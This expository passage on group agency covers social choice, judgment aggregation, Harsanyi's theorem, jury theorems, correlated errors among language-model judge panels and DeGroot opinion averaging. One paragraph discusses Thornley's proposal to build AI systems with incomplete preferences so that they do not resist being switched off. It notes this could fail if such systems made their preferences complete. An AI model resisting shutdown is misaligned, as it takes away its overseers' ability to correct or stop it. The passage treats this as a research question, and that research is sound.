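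The discursive dilemma shows that these procedures can't just collect majority opinions. Pettit therefore proposes a straw-vote procedure, in which members vote on each question, check the result against their earlier votes, and reconsider if they find a conflict. Ana, Ben and Cora would find a conflict when they voted on closure. They could then discuss whether to close the tannery after all or withdraw one of the premises. If nobody changed their vote, the council would fail as an agent and might have to dissolve.

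Whichever repair they choose, the council will hold at least one view that most of its members voted against. An outsider therefore can't work out the council's view on a question just from the members' views on that question. List and Pettit treat this as a kind of autonomy, although the council's judgments still depend entirely on its members. Pettit contrasts human groups with bee colonies, which also pursue goals, but through more or less mechanical behaviour. He describes group agents as "made, not born", in the sense that a human group works only if its members knowingly go along with it, and stays consistent only if they keep checking its judgments.

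The philosopher Leo Townsend asks who makes a group's judgments, and doubts that Pettit's account can treat groups as more than their members without making them mysterious. The straw vote suggests an answer, since only the councillors check for contradictions and repair them. The resulting judgments are still more than a summary of the councillors' opinions, because the majority opinions contradicted one another.

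Such a group can also commit itself. When someone the members have authorised to speak for the council announces an intention, it becomes the council's intention, and the council can't later excuse itself by saying it was mistaken about its own mind. Pettit argues that if the council has enough to gain from being trusted, it can even promise not to change an intention. It can't make the same promise about a belief or desire, because new evidence or changes in the world may give it reason to change it. A group agent can therefore bind itself more firmly to a plan than to the values behind it.

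### Are group agents rational?

In *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, Flanagan (2017) notes that the straw vote has its own weakness. If members vote on which judgment to give up, their preferences may form a cycle. Each councillor might most favour the repair that matches their own views, and their second and third choices might rotate like those of Condorcet's factions.

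Flanagan's main objection is broader. List and Pettit assume that group agents are rational. Since simple rules for combining members' attitudes can't guarantee rationality, they conclude that some group attitudes don't follow from such rules. Flanagan replies that we could never identify those attitudes. We can learn what a person intends by asking, but a group can't speak for itself, so we can only look at its members' votes and apply a rule. If the theorems show that group intentions can't all be both rational and determined by a rule, Flanagan argues, we should conclude that some of them aren't rational.

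Flanagan's best evidence comes from courts. People accept that a court has decided a case even when its judges' published reasons produce contradictory majorities, and the judges don't vote again to remove the contradiction. In a 1949 US Supreme Court case, Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Flanagan concludes that a group's intentions need not fit its beliefs, although the intentions must at least be free of cycles.

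This objection is convincing about many existing groups, and it counts against treating every court or committee as a fully rational agent. But it leaves open whether a group that checks its judgments could become one. Pettit's authorised spokesperson doesn't report an intention that the group already had, so outsiders can learn the intention without knowing how anyone voted. Flanagan could reply that following the spokesperson is also a rule. But rules can include a consistency check, and Flanagan accepts that an intention produced by a successful straw vote would presumably be rational.

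Kang raises a different dilemma, taking a group's belief to mean that all the members accept the result of the vote, even if grudgingly. Often they don't, as protests after elections show, and then the supposed link between the members' attitudes and the group's does not hold. If they all accept it because of a shared commitment to do so, the result is only what List calls a common attitude, one that every member shares, and a group can have common attitudes without being an agent.

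The dilemma depends on Kang's reading of group belief, which List and Pettit needn't accept. People who protest an election result usually know what the result was. Ben can likewise help close the tannery because the council decided to, while still believing the decision was wrong. The councillors then share a willingness to follow the procedure, but not the judgment it produced. Kang is right that the council depends on this willingness. If Ben and Cora ignored the decision and nobody enforced it, the tannery would stay open, whatever the council had concluded about the smoke.

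## Can the members' goals be merged into a single goal that lasts?

A group could agree on a single goal at the start and derive every later decision from it, instead of repairing contradictions between its judgments one at a time. Arrow's theorem is an obstacle to this if the members know only how each of them ranks the options. But people usually know more than that about one another. A majority vote gives equal weight to a councillor who slightly prefers a park to a clinic and one who badly needs the clinic, even if everyone in the room can see the difference.

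### How much each member cares

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to rules in which each member gives every option a number, called a utility, instead of only ranking the options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that using richer information like this is the most promising way around Arrow's theorem. The village councillors whose votes formed a cycle would have such information if they could measure on a common scale how well each project would serve them.

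| | Park | Clinic | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Councillor 2 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Councillor 3 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Lowest | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Majorities still prefer the park to the clinic, the clinic to the school and the school to the park. But the totals can't form a cycle, because they are numbers, and the clinic has the highest total. A council that cared most about its worst-off member would instead compare the lowest figure for each project and build the school.

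These two rules need different information. To add utilities, the council must compare gains and losses, such as whether councillor 2 gains more from replacing the park with the clinic (9) than the other two lose together (2 and 4). To find the worst-off member, it must compare how well off members are overall. The economist John Harsanyi (2008) points out in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that everyday comparisons are mostly of gains and losses, as when someone with a spare concert ticket wonders which friend would enjoy it most.

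Many economists and philosophers have thought it meaningless to compare different people's satisfaction, because nobody has direct access to another person's mind. Harsanyi replies that people differ in their satisfactions because of their genes, education and experience, but that the same psychological laws determine how these factors produce satisfaction in everyone. Comparing two people then means estimating something real, even if we often estimate it badly. He concedes that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very obscure kind of abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. He also assumes that the shared laws place everyone's satisfaction on one scale, which is close to what the sceptics deny.

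### Harsanyi's theorem

The council assumed that it should add utilities. In 1955 Harsanyi derived addition from weaker assumptions, using a technical notion of utility based on choices between gambles. If a person's preferences between gambles are complete and free of cycles, and meet two further conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Alice's utility is 0 for no cake, 20 for half a cake and 30 for a whole one. She is then indifferent between half a cake for certain and a two-thirds chance of a whole cake.

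The theorem, which Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states in a modern form, assumes that every member maximizes expected utility, and that the group does too. The group must also respect unanimity. If every member finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it as well. Everyone agrees on the probabilities. The group's utility for any outcome x must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with positive weights:

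U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The group must be indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, so its utility can depend only on theirs. Suppose a fair coin decides between outcomes x and y. Each member's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for x and y, and the group's must be halfway between its own utilities for x and y. Multiplying the members' utilities would break this rule. If x gives two members 0 and 2, and y gives them 2 and 0, both products are 0, so the group's utility for the coin toss should also be 0. But the coin toss gives each member an expected utility of 1, and the product of those is 1. Only a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant that doesn't affect choices, always satisfies the rule.

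A group with such a goal can rank any new option or gamble without contradicting itself. But it can't care about fair procedures for their own sake, as the economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967. If two people have equal claims to something they can't share, many groups would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. Harsanyi's group has no preference, because it values the two possible outcomes of the toss equally.

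### Where the weights come from

The theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't give their values. Alice's utilities could also be 0, 200 and 300, since these numbers describe the same preferences. Her weight would then have to fall to a tenth of its earlier value to leave the group's ranking unchanged. So a weight doesn't measure how much a member counts unless all the utilities are on a common scale, and preferences between gambles don't supply one.

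*Partial Utilitarianism* (Danan, 2022) adds that Harsanyi's weights may change arbitrarily whenever the members' preferences do. Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that the weights stay the same whatever the members want if a single rule must handle every possible list of utilities and compare any two options only by the members' utilities for those two. If it also makes no difference which member has which utilities, the weights are equal. But such a rule takes the members' utilities as given, so somebody must already have chosen the units.

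Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that an impartial judge should choose as if they had an equal chance of being any member of the group, and would therefore maximize average utility. Greaves accepts the criticism that Harsanyi's theorems establish at most a weighted sum.

Sen and the economist John Weymark also objected that utilities based on gambles may not measure well-being. Perhaps Alice enjoys the second half of a cake as much as the first and simply dislikes risk. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory gave it one, so this dispute is largely about words.

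Any positive weights produce a coherent goal, whoever is right, but the group's choices depend on which weights are used. If councillor 1's weight in the table tripled, the park would overtake the clinic, by 37 to 36. Whoever sets the weights therefore has a power like that of an agenda setter, and each councillor has a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

Harsanyi also assumes that members can compare any two options. Danan proves that if members may leave some pairs unranked, no rule of Mongin's kind can give the group a complete ranking that treats gambles consistently, unless the rule always makes the group indifferent between all options. Danan suggests using a coherent but incomplete ranking where it gives an answer, and a complete but less coherent one where it doesn't.

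### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

So far everyone has agreed on the probabilities. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example in which people disagree about them. Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel to the death. Each gives winning a utility of 1, not fighting 0, and losing −5. If each is 85% sure that he will win, each expects a utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer the duel.

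They can't both be right about their chances. Suppose that as a group they adopt a single probability p that the first man wins. His expected utility is then 6p − 5 and the other man's is 1 − 6p, which add up to −4 for any p. A group that weighs the two men equally must therefore oppose a duel that both of them want. It can favour the duel only if it gives one man more than five times the weight of the other.

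Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values* that the difficulty is general. They considered procedures that form a group's beliefs from its members' beliefs and, separately, its values from its members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when, by the members' own judgments, another is better for someone and worse for no one. Only procedures that copy a single member's beliefs meet both requirements.

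Mongin reached similar conclusions in 1995 in a more general setting. Roughly, if no member's beliefs are an average of the others' beliefs, one member's values must become the group's. If no member's values are a mixture of the others' values, one member's beliefs must become the group's.

Gilboa and colleagues blame the unanimity condition. They argue that a group has no good reason to endorse a choice on which its members agree only because their beliefs conflict. Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity". They therefore limit the condition to choices where everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. The group's values are then a weighted sum of the members' values, and its beliefs are a weighted average of theirs. This doesn't forbid the duel, but the two men's agreement no longer counts as the group's reason for it.

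That seems the right response to the duel, but when a group averages its members' beliefs, the result can depend on whether it does so before or after they see new evidence. Suppose one councillor thinks it 80% likely that the tannery's smoke is harmful and another thinks it 20% likely. They then see a medical report that both consider four times as likely if the smoke is harmful as if it is harmless. If they average their beliefs first, they start at 50% and move to 80%. If each of them reads the report first, they move to about 94% and 50%, which average 72%.

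*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can avoid this by combining beliefs geometrically, which here means multiplying the two councillors' odds and taking the square root. The answer is then 80% in either order. Dietrich proves that, under some mild conditions, a group must combine values by weighted sums and beliefs geometrically to both maximize expected utility and learn from evidence as a rational individual would.

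### A goal that drifts by design

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) respects unanimity even when it rests on conflicting beliefs. Suppose Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Both have the utilities given earlier: 0 for none of the cake, 20 for half and 30 for all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets a utility of 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement.

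No fixed weights would make the robot behave this way. If Alice's share of the total weight is below a third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between a third and two thirds it splits the cake, and above two thirds it gives everything to Alice. At exactly a third or two thirds, two divisions are equally good by the robot's weights, but even if it chooses between them by colour, one owner expects at most 20.

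Critch and Russell prove that an agreement is efficient, meaning that no change could help one owner without hurting the other by their own estimates, only if the robot always chooses the action that maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂]

Here E₁[u₁] is Alice's expected utility according to her own beliefs, and P₁(observations) is the probability she originally gave to what the robot has since seen, given its actions. The terms with a subscript 2 are the same quantities for Bob. If they start with equal weights, Alice has nine times Bob's weight after the robot sees a red cake. If they agree on all the probabilities, the relative weights never change, so Harsanyi's fixed sum is a special case.

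The shift can be very large. Suppose the robot divides ten cakes, and each owner had predicted every cake's colour separately with the same 90% confidence. After nine red cakes and one green one, Alice's weight is 9⁸ (about 43 million) times Bob's. Owners who expected to learn from the early cakes would have made less extreme predictions about the later ones, so the shift would be smaller.

Alice gains this influence by predicting colours, which has nothing to do with whether her wishes deserve more attention. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, observes that the robot acts as if either Alice or Bob had both the correct beliefs and the right utility to pursue. It therefore treats evidence about the world as evidence about what to value. Critch suggests that if a person's mind worked this way, the shift might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

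The stability of such a goal depends on whether the owners accept the reason for the change. Both accepted the rule at the start, when each expected to win. After a run of red cakes, Bob would do better to break the agreement, so it will last only if something holds him to it. Critch and Russell say that contracts of this kind help only if the parties remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. Critch also notes that an efficient agreement can still be unfair, since a robot that ignores Bob completely is efficient too.

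Gilboa and colleagues' objection to spurious unanimity also applies here. The bet always produces a total utility of 30, while splitting the cake produces 40, so an outsider would expect the pair to lose by betting, whatever the outsider believed about the colour. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice and Bob could settle their disagreement by sharing evidence, they would no longer want the bet, and the weights would not change.

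### A committee in which everyone has a veto

Members could avoid choosing weights by giving each member a veto over any change. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes a committee of two ordering pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. They will trade a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But they won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the other way around.

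A trader can't exploit this committee by charging it for a series of exchanges that leads back to where it started, though this might work on a group with a majority cycle. Every exchange the committee accepts makes at least one member better off and no member worse off, so it can never return to a pizza that it has given up. Wentworth argues that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options match those of some committee of this kind.

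However, the committee's preferences are incomplete, because it doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom. This differs from indifference, since an indifferent committee would swap one for the other if offered a small payment. The committee's final pizza depends on its first one, so two committees with identical members may keep different pizzas indefinitely because the waiter brought them different ones.

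Financial markets behave similarly, according to Wentworth. Traders accept only deals that leave them no worse off and never give away their wealth, so a market's choices depend on which traders became rich earlier, even if prices end up the same. Such a collective is free of contradictions and resists change, but its history may explain its choices better than any goal does.

### Would the committee sign its vetoes away?

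Wentworth later changed sides, persuaded by the AI researcher Nate Soares. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a veto committee wastes opportunities, and that its members can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. It uses two diners, David and John, with these utilities:

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
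| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John will veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David will veto a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to have mushroom and be offered anchovy, or to have anchovy and be offered pepperoni. With their vetoes, they would refuse either offer, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both give up these vetoes before they know which offer will come, David's expected utility rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. Their combined ranking is then complete and, from best to worst, is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

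The bargain doesn't always suit both of them. If the offer of pepperoni for anchovy is three times as likely as the other, David's expected utility falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The solution in *Why Not Subagents?* is to randomize. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with probability 1/3. They are then as likely to end up with anchovy as they were without a bargain, but they get pepperoni where they would have had mushroom. Compared with no bargain, David's expected utility rises from 2.5 to 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5.

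*Why Not Subagents?* argues that members can keep making such bargains until the committee behaves like a single agent maximizing one utility function. It acknowledges some gaps in the argument. The diners look ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the current offer when they trade. They also have to agree on how likely each offer is, or they may need bets or insurance as well, which would bring back Critch's shifting weights.

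The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks the waste comes from the committee's short-sighted veto rule rather than its incomplete preferences. Suppose David and John have mushroom and know they can trade it for anchovy, then trade the anchovy for pepperoni. Under the veto rule, they refuse the first trade and keep the mushroom. An agent with the same gaps in its preferences could look ahead, make both trades and end up with pepperoni, which it prefers to mushroom, without deciding how anchovy compares with either.

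More generally, Thornley proposes that such an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. If the agent knows what offers are coming and plans ahead, this policy protects it from being led into a loss and never makes it act against its preferences. The dispute matters in practice because Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being switched off. That plan might fail if such systems tended to make their preferences complete.

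Thornley's answer works better for a single agent than for a committee. Once the anchovy pizza arrives, David would rather keep it, and if he still has a veto, he will block the second exchange. John can foresee this, so he will refuse the first. To carry out the plan, David must bind himself in advance, so the committee still needs a contract, though only for these two exchanges.

Such contracts turn the committee into a single maximizer only to the extent that they cover its choices. Critch and Russell's proof implies that a binding plan maximizes some weighted sum of the members' expected utilities if no alternative would be better for every member. But the members could use different weights in their next plan. One contract covering every choice they might face would give them a single goal. If they sign separate contracts as occasions arise, they may act like one agent under each contract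 and still have no settled preference about anything they didn't foresee.

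## When is a crowd's judgment better than its members' judgments?

A council that never contradicts itself can still be wrong about whether the tannery's smoke makes people ill. On a question of fact like this, a group that pools its members' judgments can be more accurate than most of them, and sometimes than any of them. How much it gains depends on how accurate the members are and whether they make the same mistakes.

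### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of n members has the same probability p of choosing the correct one. Their votes are also independent, so learning that one member is wrong tells us nothing about the others. With an odd number of members, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

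where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k members are right. If three members are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

To see why larger groups do better, suppose two people join a group with an odd number of members. They change the result only if the vote was within one of going the other way and both of them vote against the existing majority. If the majority was wrong by one vote, the newcomers correct it when both are right. If it was right by one vote, they spoil it when both are wrong. Writing m for the smallest possible majority, (n + 1)/2, the net gain is

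P(n + 2) − P(n) = C(n, m) × [p(1 − p)]ᵐ × (2p − 1)

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. As the group grows, the share of correct votes converges to p, so the majority becomes almost certain to be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

| Members | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
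| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Members can easily be right less than half the time on a complicated question, even if they are good at judging each part of it. In an example from List, a university committee should give a lecturer tenure only if the lecturer excels at both teaching and research. Suppose each member judges each of these correctly 65% of the time. A member will then recognise a lecturer who excels at both only 42% of the time (0.65 × 0.65). If 101 such members vote directly on tenure, a majority will support this lecturer only about 6% of the time. If they instead vote separately on teaching and research, and grant tenure when both votes pass, the lecturer will get tenure more than 99% of the time. This is a further reason for a council to decide by premises, provided that its members vote honestly.

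### Averaging guesses

When members estimate a quantity, the group can average their guesses. Suppose three villagers guess how many people work at the tannery, and the true number is 50.

| | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager 1 | 40 | 100 | 225 |
| Villager 2 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| Villager 3 | 70 | 400 | 225 |
| Average | 55 | 175 | 150 |

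The average guess is 5 too high, so the group's squared error is 25, which is exactly 175 − 150. The same relation holds for any guesses. If the members guess x₁, …, xₙ, their average is c and the truth is t, then

(c − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − c)²

The proof is to write each member's error as (xᵢ − c) + (c − t), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because the members' differences from their average add up to zero.

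The last term is the variance of the guesses. Since a variance can't be negative, the group's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, whether or not the members are competent or independent. But the group may do no better than its best member, and here it only ties with villager 2. More variety can also make the group less accurate. If villager 3 had guessed 85, the variance would have risen from 150 to 350, but the average squared error would have risen from 175 to 450, and the group's squared error from 25 to 100.

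Variety also does not remove an error that everyone shares. If all three guesses had been 20 higher, their variance would still have been 150, and the group's guess would have been 25 too high. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that the average of many independent guesses approaches the truth only if people's guesses are right on average, and they are suspicious of that condition.

### Does diversity beat ability?

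Members can also pool their methods of solving a problem. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled people who improve a solution step by step until they get stuck. In the model, a team chosen at random did better than a team of the best individual performers. *The Logic of Diversity* illustrates this result with solvers who take turns, each starting where the last one stopped. A solver who does badly alone may still know a way forward from a point where better solvers are stuck.

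Their theorem assumes that one kind of solver is better than all the others but doesn't always find the best solution. It also assumes that wherever one kind gets stuck, some other kind can make progress. In a large enough pool, the top performers are all of the same best kind, so they get stuck in the same places. A large enough random team includes every kind, so it never gets stuck.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson rejects Hong and Page's summary that "diversity trumps ability", calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed" and treats them as a misuse of mathematics. She argues that the theorem more or less assumes its conclusion, because it compares a team that has every method with a team of clones. The clones lose because they are identical, so their loss is little evidence about real groups of talented people, who usually differ from one another.

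Thompson also worries about how people use the result, at a time when diversity affects university admissions and hiring. In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that investing in diversity makes business sense for companies. But the theorem is about different methods of searching for a solution, and it doesn't show whether people from different backgrounds search differently.

*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* repeated Hong and Page's simulations and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that their models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does. The models still illustrate why adding a weaker solver with a different method might help a team when adding a second copy of its best solver would not.

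### What shared errors cost

Identical members are the extreme case of correlated errors. In less extreme cases, we can work out how many independent members a group is worth. Suppose each member's error has variance σ², and any two members' errors correlate at r. The variance of the average error is then

σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

because it combines n individual variances with n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each, all divided by n². With independent errors, the average of k members would have variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated members are worth

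n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. At r = 0.2, 10 members are worth 3.6, 100 are worth 4.8, and no crowd is worth more than 5, since the formula approaches 1/r. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses the same variance formula for votes that are simply right or wrong. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general model and found that the upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

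Members' errors can become correlated because they talk or copy earlier votes, but this can also happen without any contact between them. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that a secret ballot stops votes from influencing one another but does not make them independent, because the jurors have still heard the same witnesses, learned the same concepts and sat in the same hot room.

Suppose the evidence is good in three quarters of trials and misleading in the rest. Each juror is right 70% of the time when the evidence is good and 30% of the time when it is misleading, which makes 60% overall, as in the first column of the table above. An enormous jury will be right in nearly all the trials with good evidence and wrong in nearly all the others, so it can't do better than 75%. Eleven independent jurors who are each right 60% of the time would do as well. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that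 even a very large group is only as good as the facts available to it.

Groups worth the same number of independent members can differ in how often their majorities are right. In this example, jurors' errors correlate at 0.125, so no jury is worth more than eight independent jurors. A formula in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) implies that if the quality of the evidence instead varied smoothly from trial to trial, the majority of a jury with the same 60% individual accuracy and almost the same correlation could be right at most about 71% of the time.

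### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use panels of language models from different companies to judge other models' work, but these models' opinions are less independent than they might seem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. People would probably exceed a third as well, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But the paper also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

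In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and no number of similar models would be equivalent to more than 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% in a simulation where the models had the same individual weaknesses but made their errors independently. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

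Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. That comparison probably favours people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. If most annotators misread a sentence in the same way, a model that read it properly was marked wrong.

Newer models still seem to make correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models. On a second dataset, where the strong models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better, with 71%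 against 68%. A group designer may therefore have to give up some individual accuracy to gain independence, and whether that improves the group's judgment depends on the task.

A panel can also do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. The paper attributes the majority's lower score to shared errors, since models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

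Shared errors are probably not the whole explanation, because weak members can make a majority less accurate than its best member even when all errors are independent. If one member is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their majority is right only 79% of the time. Matching the 90% member would take about forty independent members who are each right 60% of the time. Relying on the best member requires identifying them, which takes some questions with known answers.

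### Sameness where there is no right answer

Variety can be valuable even on open-ended questions, where no answer is wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Answers from different models scored between 0.71 and 0.82 on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Jiang and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output. In either case, the models would have lost variety through their training, without communicating while they answered.

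Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect. Jiang and colleagues used unrelated answers, which score about 0.11, as a baseline, but any two sensible answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead examined pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

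Schaeffer and colleagues also found the river in about 80% of the metaphors for time they collected from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers for comparison. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Wenger and Kenett, which compared models with people and found that the models' creative answers resembled one another much more than people's did. Models therefore seem likely to be less varied than people, though nobody has measured the difference on Jiang and colleagues' requests. Rewording the request can help a little. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for more original metaphors, the answers became less similar and relied less on the most common idea, but the number of different ideas didn't clearly rise.

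### Can a crowd be right about values?

To measure how correlated people's errors are, researchers need to know the right answers, and there are no agreed answers to questions of value such as whether health matters more than jobs. If a thousand people agree, it may be because they all recognized the right answer or because they had the same teachers, and counting them won't show which. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that jury theorems can apply to values if there is a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on how the group decides.

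Moral realists think there is such a standard, because they believe moral facts hold whatever anyone thinks. The jury theorem then applies to values as it does to smoke, but so does the problem of shared errors. People take many of their values from their parents, religion and laws. In a society that practises slavery, most free people may grow up thinking it acceptable. They would then do worse than chance on that question, and a larger crowd of them would be even more likely to be wrong. A realist should therefore give more weight to agreement among people with very different upbringings than to agreement among the same number of people with similar ones.

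Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. If a value judgment only expresses an attitude, averaging has no errors to cancel, and the result only summarises the crowd's attitudes. The crowd can still be right about what suits its members and about facts that matter to its values, such as whether a second chamber would have stabilised France in 1789.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe jury theorems in which each person judges only their own interests. Suppose a clinic would suit 60% of villagers better than a park, and each villager is right about their own interests 70% of the time. On average, 54% will vote for the clinic (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). If their mistakes are independent, a large village will almost certainly choose the option that suits most people. But the villagers must all answer the same question. If some vote for what suits them and others for what they think is best for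 the village, it is unclear what would make the result correct.

Constructivists, whose position is between these two, think that moral facts exist but that people create them, for example through the principles a society has accepted. Dietrich and Spiekermann say that such facts can serve as the standard if they exist before the group decides. If the village long ago accepted that nobody may profit by making their neighbours ill, councillors can be right or wrong about whether the tannery breaks that rule, and pooling their judgments may help.

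Proceduralists judge a decision by whether the group made it fairly, for instance by giving everyone an equal vote. They have no separate standard by which the decision could be correct, so they can't defend large groups on the grounds that crowds know better. They do have other arguments for including everyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann discuss one from the philosopher David Estlund, who accepts that some people may be better judges than others. Estlund argues that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so the people left out could rightly object to being ruled by them.

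## What do members come to agree on when they influence one another?

The jury theorem requires members who judge independently, but the members of a collective influence one another by definition. When people exchange views, their opinions usually move closer together. Where they end up depends on what each person thought at the start and on who listens to whom, which may be unrelated to who is right.

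### Repeated averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed the standard simple model of this process in 1974. Each member's view is a number. In every round, each member replaces it with a weighted average of the views they listen to, including their own, and the weights never change. If Tᵢⱼ is the weight that member i gives to member j, and pᵢ(t) is i's view after t rounds, then

pᵢ(t + 1) = Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + Tᵢ₂p₂(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)

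where each member's weights add up to 1.

Suppose three villagers, A, B and C, are discussing how many hours a day the tannery may run. A wants 9 hours, and B and C want none. A gives weight 0.6 to A's own view and 0.2 to each of the others' views. B and C each give weight 0.5 to their own view and 0.5 to A's.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.04 | 4.95 | 4.95 |
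| 3 | 5.004 | 4.995 | 4.995 |

They settle on 5 hours, although their first views average 3. The final view is a weighted average of the first views, and the weight on a member's first view is that member's influence. Influence comes from being heard by people who are themselves influential, so the three influences must satisfy

s_A = 0.6s_A + 0.5s_B + 0.5s_C
s_B = 0.2s_A + 0.5s_B
s_C = 0.2s_A + 0.5s_C

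The last two equations give B and C each 0.4 times A's influence. The three influences add up to 1, so A has 5/9 and B and C have 2/9 each, and 5/9 of 9 is 5.

Part of A's influence comes from hearing its own opinion repeated. After one round, half of B's view is A's first view, but A still averages it in as if B had thought of it independently. No member corrects for hearing the same opinion twice. A ends up counting for more than B and C together, although nobody decided that it should.

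Agreement is almost inevitable in this model. If everyone listens to everyone else, at least indirectly, someone with the lowest view always hears a higher one and someone with the highest hears a lower one, so the gap closes. The exceptions are groups whose views keep cycling, such as two people who swap views forever because each completely adopts the other's.

### When a large network judges well

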